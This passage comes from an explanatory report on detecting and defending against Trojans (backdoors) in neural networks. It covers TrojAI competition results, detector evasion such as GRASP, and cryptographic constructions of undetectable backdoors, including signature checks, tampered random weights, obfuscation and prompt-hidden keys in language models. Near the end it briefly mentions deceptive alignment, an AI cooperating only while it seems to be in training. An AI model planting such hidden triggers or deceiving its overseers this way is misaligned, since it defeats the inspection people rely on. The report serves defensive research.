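Reese and colleagues tested how specialised the detectors were by running those submitted to three image-classification rounds, in August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021, on the models from all three. Many did well only on models from their own round. One team's December detectors did well on December's models and poorly on the other two sets. The best August detectors kept a little of their accuracy on December's models and did poorly on February's.

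One team's detectors improved in this respect. Its February detectors also did well on the August models and reasonably well on the December ones. But the August and December models were already public, so the team could have used them to develop the February detectors. A buyer needs a detector that works on later models, and the August detectors' results on later models are a better guide to that.

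Some detectors also overfitted to their training models. In the February 2021 round, one team's early submissions were very accurate on the training models but poor on the hidden ones. A later version did worse on the training models but better on the hidden ones. None of the teams examined did much better on the main test set than on the second hidden set, so they probably hadn't tuned their detectors to the test through repeated submissions.

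The testers also looked for the kinds of model that good detectors got wrong. The table compares the detectors' accuracy on the harder models with their accuracy on the other models in the same round.

| Round | Harder models | Right on these | Right on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | Name-recognition models with a phrase as the trigger | 32% | 86% |
| August 2022 | Object detectors whose trigger changes an object's label | 67% | 89% |
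| August 2022 | Object detectors trained for four or more passes through the data | 75% | 94% |
| September 2022 | Image classifiers with fewer than 15 classes | 76% | 87% |
| August 2023 | Question-answering models with the TinyRoBERTa architecture | 74% | 88% |

A detector can therefore score well overall and still usually miss one type of trigger. These comparisons were not controlled, because several settings often varied together. Some patterns also reversed between rounds. Detectors did worse on less accurate models in February 2021, but worse on more accurate ones in September 2022. A buyer could not use such patterns to predict how a detector would do on a new model.

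Model architecture had little effect on the detectors' accuracy in several rounds. In February 2021, it changed accuracy by only about half a percentage point. But the teams had training models from the same process, so these results do not show that the detectors would work on an architecture absent from those models. The testers hoped to run older detectors on the September 2022 models, but after a software update those detectors could not load them.

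One detector for game-playing agents transferred well to a new environment. It measured how strongly each part of an agent's view affected the agent's choices. It scored 0.99 on agents trained in a simple grid with lava and, without adjustment, 0.98 on agents trained in a new version with randomly placed lava and a different trigger. This may be because the detector did not depend on the details of the trigger.

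In *Odyssey* (2020), another detector lost only 2% of its accuracy on image filters it had not been trained on. It did worst on adversarially trained TrojAI models. The paper attributes this partly to having only five images per class and partly to the way adversarial training changes the boundaries between classes.

### Attackers who know the method

A hidden test set does not show how a detector would perform against an attacker who has studied it. To look into this, TrojAI's testers tried existing detectors on several kinds of attack while preparing a round on Android malware classifiers. The best detector had a ROC-AUC of 0.87 overall but only 0.62 against one way of choosing the trigger. An attacker who knew this could choose the trigger that way.

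A TrojAI team at Indiana University also designed an attack, GRASP, to evade trigger inversion. The team had noticed that slightly altering the trigger usually changes a trojaned network's output only a little. A search can therefore approach the trigger step by step, because even a rough version has some effect. GRASP changes how the network responds near the trigger so that rough versions no longer guide the search. It evaded gradient-based inversion without making the Trojan less effective.

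### Less reliable Trojans

An attacker might also accept a Trojan that works only some of the time. Reese and colleagues tested whether a low attack success rate makes Trojans harder to detect. A low rate made little difference in question-answering models, where the median detector's ROC-AUC fell by less than 0.05.

The language-model test had only 12 of these less reliable models. Four detectors that had scored perfectly in the original round varied widely on them, and the worst did about as well as guessing. The exact scores are uncertain with so few models, but the detectors that scored perfectly on reliable Trojans clearly did not all do well on less reliable ones.

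BAIT's formula suggests one reason some language-model detectors might be affected. In the earlier ten-token example, the trigger produced the whole target with a probability of 0.8, and the lower limit for the last token was 0.78. If that probability is only 0.3, the limit falls to about 0.27. The model may still complete the target with high confidence, but the formula no longer guarantees it.

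### Combining detectors

Combining detectors that make different mistakes can correct some of their errors. The testers trained a set of decision trees to combine the scores of each team's best detector. They did this for 11 rounds. In each round, they trained the trees on four fifths of the test models, tested them on the remaining fifth, and repeated the process until every model had been used for testing.

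The combination had a lower cross-entropy than the best single detector in 10 of the 11 rounds. In the sentiment round of March 2021, for example, the combination scored 0.134 and the best single detector 0.252. The exception was the second round, where the combination's cross-entropy was slightly higher, at 0.334 compared with 0.324.

Part of this gain may come from better confidence levels, which lower cross-entropy. The decision trees also learned from the correct answers for other test models, which the teams never saw. A buyer would need a similar collection of labelled models to train the combination. Reese and colleagues also found that combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from one team. One team's detectors may share a method and so fail on the same models, which would explain this result.

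### Other competitions

The organisers of the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, a contest at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, planted Trojans designed to evade detection in image classifiers for four datasets. According to *DeBackdoor*, the best of the 39 submissions was a classifier trained on the weights of the 1,000 models that the organisers supplied. A buyer rarely has that many labelled models of the right kind to train a detector on.

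*DeBackdoor* also presents a detector that does not need such a collection, and reports that it beat all 39 submissions. The detector did less well on handwritten digits, where some triggers were as large as 10 × 10 pixels.

The linear weight classifier also did well on the 2022 models, but only after their weights were sorted. These networks had started from random weights, so their hidden neurons had no common order. Sorting raised the ROC-AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for digits and from 0.44 to 0.90 for road signs. On TrojAI's image classifiers of September 2022, sorting lowered it from 1.00 to 0.80 for one architecture. Those networks had started from published models, whose common order contains useful information that sorting destroys. An inspector who doesn't know which kind of weights a network started from may therefore choose the wrong version of the detector.

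In a separate experiment with small classifiers of clothing images, the sorted version scored up to 0.99 on a kind of trigger absent from its training.

The organisers of the 2023 challenge switched to language models, gave entrants the target texts and asked them to find the triggers. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024) describes scoring entrants on whether their phrases produced the target and on recall, meaning how closely the phrases matched the planted triggers. Entrants found many phrases that worked, but the best recall was only about 0.16, and randomly sampling sentences similar to the example triggers did about as well. An inspector who knew the exact target could thus show that the model was exploitable without learning which phrase the attacker intended to use.

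A 2024 competition at SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, tested whether people could use recovered triggers. The organisers had 100 people judge the entrants' reconstructions of triggers from an image classifier.

In the Rayan AI Contest, entrants had to detect Trojans of unknown types using only the model and 1% of its training data. Some triggers differed from one image to the next. *No Trust Issues Here* (2025) reports that the winners started from an existing detector that was about 60% accurate and improved it substantially by changing how it searched and how it decided whether a result was unusual.

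Tests in 2026 found similar gaps in how detectors perform on language models. BAIT did worse on Microsoft's trojaned models than on its developers' own. *ToxScreen* reported that gradient-based searches failed to recover the planted triggers.

### Limits in size and variety

Evidence is scarcest for the largest models, because testing a detector properly takes many trojaned and clean models, which becomes expensive as the models grow. TrojAI's three language-model rounds, one of which was about repair, had only 194 models in total. TrojAI's largest models had 9 billion parameters, and BAIT's developers tested their detector on a few with 70 billion.

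The attacks were also less varied than those an inspector might face. TrojAI's text triggers were words or short phrases. The programme did not test triggers that span a whole text, such as its style, or Trojans in a network's architecture. Reese and colleagues conclude that large language models make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible", because there are so many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation. The perfect scores of April 2024 show that this conclusion is too strong for Trojans with a fixed target, but the October round supports it for Trojans whose output varies.

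## Undetectable Trojans: what has been proved

Cryptographers have proved that no detector can catch certain specially built Trojans, provided that some mathematical problems are as hard to solve as they appear. Each proof covers a particular class of networks and a particular kind of inspector.

### Undetectability as a game

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives precise definitions of undetectability, which amount to a game. A referee tosses a coin to decide whether to train a network honestly or use the attacker's procedure, which produces a trojaned network and a secret key for triggering it. The inspector receives the network and has to say which procedure produced it. The inspector may know both procedures in full, but not the key.

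The inspector's score is called the advantage:

```
advantage = (share of trojaned networks flagged) − (share of honest networks flagged)
```

Guessing gives an advantage of 0 and perfect detection gives 1. The detector for Lazarus edits had an advantage of 0.914 − 0.097, or about 0.82.

The game has black-box and white-box versions. According to *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026), the inspector in the white-box version gets the training data as well as the weights.

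Undetectability also depends on the inspector's computing power. A Trojan is computationally undetectable if every efficient test has a negligible advantage. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, a security parameter such as the key length. An advantage is negligible if it shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or 1 over any other fixed power of n. A Trojan is statistically undetectable if even an inspector with unlimited time has almost no advantage.

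The inspector can detect the toy network's Trojan even in the black-box game, by submitting an image with the corner lit. The result also depends on what counts as honest training, because the inspector compares the network with what an honest supplier would have delivered.

### A Trojan that checks a signature

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues imagine a bank that buys a loan classifier from an outside firm. The firm can use a digital signature to sell guaranteed approvals, telling customers how to change a few insignificant digits in their applications.

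A signer can sign any message with a secret signing key, and publishes a verification key that anyone can use to check the signatures. Without the signing key, nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature for a new message, even after seeing many signed ones.

The firm adds a circuit that runs beside the original network and follows this rule:

```
if the input contains a valid signature:   give the answer that the input asks for
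otherwise:                                 give the original network's answer
```

For example, a greyscale image of 28 × 28 pixels has 784 brightness values from 0 to 255. Changing the last binary digit of a value shifts it by only one level, which is not visible, so the attacker has 784 bits to write in. One common type of signature takes 512 bits, and one more bit can hold the desired answer. The attacker signs the rest of the image together with that answer, then writes the signature and the answer into the last digits.

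The trojaned network gives the same answers as the original unless a query contains a valid signature. Any efficient inspector who could tell the two networks apart by submitting queries could therefore also forge signatures efficiently. The proof works for any classifier and assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

More testing and query-based trigger inversion therefore do not help. The signature depends on the rest of the image, so no single patch works on every image. A signature with one wrong bit is also as invalid as a random string, so an almost correct guess gives the search nothing to follow.

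An inspector who has the weights still can't efficiently find an input on which the trojaned network and the original differ, but may be able to detect the Trojan without one. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues did not try to hide the circuit, and a reader of the weights might well notice a signature check that an image classifier doesn't need. An inspector could also force the circuit's last neuron to be active, as ABS does with suspect neurons, which would override the network's normal answer. The researchers showed that some signature checks fit into a four-layer network that might pass for a trained one, but they did not prove that it would fool an inspector. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes a similar gap in language models. An earlier construction built cryptographic functions into a model's weights so that no efficient search can set off the Trojan, but an inspector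 might still be able to detect it.

Fine-tuning usually leaves the signature Trojan intact. The signature check fails on every ordinary input, so, like h3 in the toy network, it has no effect that gradient descent could correct. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues also showed how to protect any network of simple on-off neurons from fine-tuning. The attacker installs three copies of the network and takes a majority vote of their outputs. Changing one weight affects at most one copy, so it can't change the vote. Gradient descent measures the effect of each weight separately, so it finds no effect and leaves the weights unchanged.

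### Tampering only with the random numbers

For the white-box game, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues turned to random-feature networks, in which the developer draws the first layer's weights at random and trains only the last layer. In one type, called random Fourier features, the answer is the sign of

```
w₁·cos(2π(g₁·x + b₁)) + … + wₘ·cos(2π(gₘ·x + bₘ))
```

Here x is the input, each g is a list of random weights, each b is a random number, and g·x means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Training determines only the w's.

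The attacker picks a secret key k and draws each g so that g·k is very close to 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 or another half-integer. Adding k to an input then shifts every cosine by half a turn plus some number of full turns, which reverses its sign. The sum and the answer therefore change sign too.

Suppose k = (1, 1), g₁ = (0.2, 0.3) and g₂ = (1.1, 0.4), so that g₁·k = 0.5 and g₂·k = 1.5. Let both b's be zero, w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −0.5.

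| Input | First cosine | Second cosine | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = (0.5, 0) | 0.81 | −0.95 | 1.28 |
| x + k = (1.5, 1) | −0.81 | 0.95 | −1.28 |

The attacker runs the honest training algorithm on honest data and changes only how the g's are drawn. A client who verified every training step would still accept the network unless they also verified the random numbers. Tracing dependencies cannot reveal the Trojan because the network has the same connections as an honest one, and in this case inspecting the values of the weights doesn't help either.

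To win the game, an inspector would have to distinguish the attacker's g's from honest ones, because every later step is the same. The attacker's g's fall into thin, evenly spaced layers only along the direction of k. In most directions they look like ordinary draws from a normal distribution, and a space with many dimensions has far too many directions to try. Finding this hidden pattern is a version of the Continuous Learning With Errors problem. An efficient solution to that problem would give an efficient quantum algorithm for certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers assume that these lattice problems are hard even for quantum computers, and much of post-quantum cryptography relies on that assumption.

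A second construction does the same for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. It relies on the difficulty of sparse PCA, the problem of detecting a faint pattern that involves only a few coordinates of random data.

The random Fourier Trojan has two weaknesses. First, anyone who sees an input before and after triggering can subtract one from the other to get the key k, which works on every other input too. The second is more serious. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026), crediting Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn, reports that anyone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples for these networks than the key provides, so the Trojan's owner gains little from it even though it is undetectable.

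### Hiding the Trojan by obfuscation

An attacker could combine the two approaches by inserting the signature Trojan, which works in any classifier, and then scrambling the network so that nobody can read the circuit. Indistinguishability obfuscation rewrites a program to hide how it works. If two programs of the same size give the same output on every input, no efficient test can tell their obfuscated versions apart. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues warned that this guarantee is too weak by itself. It applies only to programs whose outputs always match, and a trojaned network's outputs differ from the original's on triggered inputs.

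Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, found a way around this. First, they assumed that honest suppliers also obfuscate their networks, for example to protect trade secrets or private training data. Second, they used a pseudorandom generator, a function that stretches a short random string, the seed, into a longer string that no efficient test can distinguish from a truly random one.

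The attacker stores a long string R in the network. The Trojan acts only if the input contains a seed that stretches to R, along with a valid signature. The idea of the proof is to compare three obfuscated networks of equal size:

1. The first is the honest network.
2. The second also contains the check, but R is truly random. With 128-bit seeds and 256-bit strings, there are 2¹²⁸ seeds and 2²⁵⁶ possible strings, so almost certainly no seed produces R. The check never passes, and the network agrees with the first on every input. Obfuscation therefore makes the two indistinguishable.
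3. The third is the trojaned network, in which R comes from the attacker's secret seed. Distinguishing it from the second would mean distinguishing a pseudorandom string from a random one.

Therefore, no efficient inspector can distinguish the first from the third, even with all the weights. Separately, the signature stops anyone who has seen one triggered input from copying its seed into others.

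The theorem covers any training method followed by obfuscation, and it assumes that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. The supplier converts the trained network into a circuit of logic gates, obfuscates the circuit and converts it back into a network. Kalavasis and colleagues extended the idea to language models by hiding the key in the wording of a prompt. But indistinguishability obfuscation is far too slow for practical use.

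The proof also shows why Wurm's result that Trojan detection is hard in the worst case does not give an attacker an undetectable Trojan. A problem can have very hard instances that no one knows how to generate. Kalavasis and colleagues considered hiding the Trojan behind a hard logic puzzle and rejected the idea for this reason. With a pseudorandom generator, by assumption, a randomly chosen seed is enough to produce a hard instance.

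### When even unlimited time does not help

An inspector with unlimited time could break all of these Trojans by trying every possible key. Bogdanov and colleagues built one that withstands even this inspector. Their networks can have any number of layers, but must meet three conditions:

- The first layer multiplies the input by a matrix A of random, normally distributed weights that training never changes. It compresses n input values into a much smaller number, m.
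- The later layers neither stretch nor shrink differences between their inputs too much.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a limited range, such as pixel values.

The key to this Trojan is a list z of +1s and −1s for which A·z is almost zero, so adding z to any input barely changes the output, rather than producing a target output. For example, suppose A has the single row (0.5, 1.1, 0.9, 0.3) and z is (1, −1, 1, −1). The inputs (10, 20, 30, 40) and (11, 19, 31, 39) both give 66, so every later layer computes the same values for both. An attacker could use such collisions to cause false matches or to hide a change that the system should have detected.

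Nearly every honestly drawn matrix also has many such lists when n is much larger than m, because there are 2ⁿ possible lists of signs and only m numbers to bring close to zero. The attacker chooses z first and then draws a matrix to suit it, which favours matrices for which more lists work. This bias is slight because the number of lists that work varies little from matrix to matrix, so honest training could have produced the attacker's network with almost the same probability. But the attacker knows a key, and if the usual lattice problems are hard, nobody else can efficiently find a collision that is nearly as close.

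The slight bias gives the inspector an advantage of roughly √(m/n), which can be achieved by simply squaring the first layer's weights and adding them up. Because A·z is almost zero, the total is about m lower than the mn expected for an honest matrix. With n = 1,000,000 and m = 1,000, it falls from 1,000,000,000 to 999,999,000 on average, but chance typically moves it by about 45,000, so the inspector would be right about 50.4% of the time. Bogdanov and colleagues proved that, apart from a logarithmic factor, no test can have a larger advantage, however long it runs. If a supplier trojaned 10,000 such networks, each with its own key, the combined shortfall would exceed two standard deviations, and an inspector who examined all of them would begin to see evidence.

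The researchers also built a small network for pictures of clothing, with n = 784 and m = 256. Because √(m/n) is 0.57, the theorem gives little assurance for this network, and they left the exact advantage for future work. In separate tests on a single layer with n = 100 and m = 10, the planted key brought the output to within about 10⁻¹⁰ of zero, while the best of three search methods reached 0.03. The statistical guarantee does not cover a key this good, because an honestly generated matrix of this size would be unlikely to have one. The researchers think efficient tests would still fail to detect it, but they have not proved this.

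### Does it follow that inspection is hopeless?

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues concluded that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted supplier must assume the risk of a planted Trojan. Whether inspection is also pointless, because an attacker can always choose an undetectable Trojan, depends partly on which networks the theorems cover.

| Construction | Networks covered | Inspector it defeats | Assumption | What the key does |
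|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check | Any classifier | Black-box, efficient | One-way functions | Forces a chosen answer |
| Random Fourier features | One hidden layer with random weights | White-box, efficient | Hard lattice problems | Reverses the answer |
| Random ReLU features | One hidden layer with random weights | White-box, efficient | Hardness of sparse PCA | Changes the answer |
| Obfuscation | Any network, if honest suppliers also obfuscate | White-box, efficient | Obfuscation and one-way functions | Forces a chosen answer |
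| Compressing first layer | Deep networks that meet the three conditions | White-box, with unlimited time | None for hiding it; hard lattice problems for keeping others from matching it | Makes different inputs look the same |

The white-box rows do not cover most models that people download. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the 2022 white-box proofs require weights drawn from a known random distribution, while a pretrained model has fixed weights whose distribution nobody can write down. A buyer can also refuse obfuscated networks.

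The reply is that the signature Trojan applies to every classifier behind a web service, where customers can only submit queries. Researchers are also extending the white-box constructions to more realistic networks. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* adapts the sparse-PCA idea to pretrained image classifiers, and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* attempts something similar for modern networks. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, the second paper shows that its Trojans survived several existing defences but does not prove that they would survive all of them.

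A buyer could also defeat the random-feature Trojans by supplying the random numbers and requiring proof that the supplier used them. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues discuss this option, but producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training. This approach also suits only a buyer who knows which training algorithm to use and needs someone to run it. A buyer who relies on the supplier's expertise would have nothing to check the training against.

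Another objection is that Trojans planted by ordinary training often leave marks (see "Weight signatures"). Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues accept this, and think that poisoned data probably can't produce a white-box undetectable Trojan, because methods such as Spectral Signatures find its traces. Inspection therefore remains useful against an attacker who can only add examples to a dataset, and so can't install a signature check or choose the random numbers. But a supplier who controls the whole training process can choose a method that leaves no such marks.

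### Removing a Trojan without finding it

A defender may be able to neutralise a Trojan without detecting it. One approach is to add random noise to several copies of each input and average the network's answers. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that this works against triggers much smaller than the noise, if the correct answers vary smoothly with the input. But an attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger trigger.

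Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, point out another weakness of averaging a model's answers over nearby inputs. An attacker who wants a wrong answer for one person's tax return can make the model wrong about everything close to that return, so the average is wrong too. The paper's method instead runs the model on random inputs elsewhere and works out the answer from those results.

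Suppose the correct answers follow the line y = 2x + 1, and the supplier's model is right almost everywhere but outputs 100 at x = 3. To find the answer at x = 3 without querying that point, the defender queries two random points, say x = 1 and x = 6, and gets 3 and 13. The line through these points gives the correct answer, 7, at x = 3. Repeating this with other random points and taking the median protects against the occasional wrong answer.

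When inputs have many features, the defender picks two points that lie on a line with the input in question. The defender chooses the points together, but each one by itself is distributed like a random input. The attacker can't corrupt many such points without making the model visibly inaccurate. The number of queries does not grow with the number of features, and the defender needs no labelled data. Training a new model would take at least about as many labelled examples as there are features.

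This method reduces precision. With 100 features, guaranteeing answers accurate to within 1 unit requires a supplied model that is accurate to within 1/2,000 of a unit on most inputs. A refined version loses less precision if the noise in the correct answers is harmless. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues also have methods for tasks close to a polynomial and for a class of functions that includes shallow decision trees. For that class, they can recover an entire clean model.

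The defender is guaranteed essentially the same answers whichever accurate model the supplier sent, so the supplier's secret choices no longer matter. The model only has to be accurate, which the defender can check on random examples. The task's correct answers must also be close to a function of the right kind.

This shows that an undetectable Trojan can sometimes be stopped, but it doesn't yet help most buyers, because nobody has shown that the correct labels for photographs, or good answers to questions, are close to a function of this kind. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that such methods could eventually work on real models.

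### When a defender can recognise the trigger

A defender could also accept a suspect model and try to catch the trigger when it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied when this is possible, using another game:

1. The attacker chooses an honest classifier and the distribution of its inputs.
2. The referee draws a random input from that distribution to be the trigger.
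3. The attacker alters the classifier to give a different answer on the trigger. The two versions may disagree on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the honest classifier with a random input or the altered one with the trigger, and must say which.

The random choice of trigger in step 2 is essential. If the attacker could choose the trigger, either classifier could be the original and the other the altered version, and the defender would have no way to tell which was which.

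For a defender with unlimited time, the result depends on the VC dimension of the family of classifiers, which is the largest number of inputs that the family can label in every possible way. For example, the rule "yes if x is above t" can label any one point either way by changing t. It can't label the smaller of two points "yes" and the larger "no", so its VC dimension is 1. Christiano and colleagues proved that the defender can succeed almost every time if and only if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension.

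When the VC dimension is 10, some set of ten inputs can have any combination of labels. If those are the only inputs in use, the attacker can change the label of one, making ε 1/10, and the altered classifier looks as normal as the original.

Suppose the attacker can change the classifier's output on only 1 input in 10,000. To check an input, the defender draws about 2,000 random inputs, labels them with the suspect classifier and trains a new classifier on them. The sample contains no inputs with changed outputs about 82% of the time, and 2,000 examples are enough to learn a classifier that is wrong on at most about 0.5% of inputs. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and rejects the input being checked if most of the new classifiers label it differently from the suspect one.

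The general version of this method takes far too long to run, but an efficient defence exists for any family that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples. If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, however, no efficient defence works for the family of all logic circuits of moderate size, because the attacker can hide a single exception inside an obfuscated circuit.

Defence can also be easier than learning. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about its input until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. If the inputs are random bits, a leaf 20 questions deep receives about one input in a million, so in a tree with 1,000 leaves, at most 0.1% of inputs reach a leaf that deep. An attacker who changes the answer on very few inputs usually needs a deep leaf, so the defender only has to check the depth of the leaf that the current input reaches.

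Christiano and colleagues call such a defence mechanistic because it examines how the model computed its answer. In a network, a similar clue would be a neuron like h3, which is active on this input and almost no other. But an attacker can avoid leaving such a clue. Thomas Read found two logical formulas that disagree on exactly one input, although every gate in the altered formula receives each possible combination of input values at least one time in eight, so a defender looking for a gate in an unusual state would find none. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form exposes the exception, and Christiano and colleagues suggest this as a possible defence.

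These positive results are of limited use against a real attacker, who can usually choose the trigger. Christiano and colleagues are mainly interested in deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system learns to cooperate only while it seems to be in training. Nobody chooses the trigger at random in that case either, so the proofs do not apply. But the developer would have a record of the whole training process, which the defender in the game lacks. Anyone who has the secret key that the attacker used to build the obfuscated circuit can easily find its trigger.
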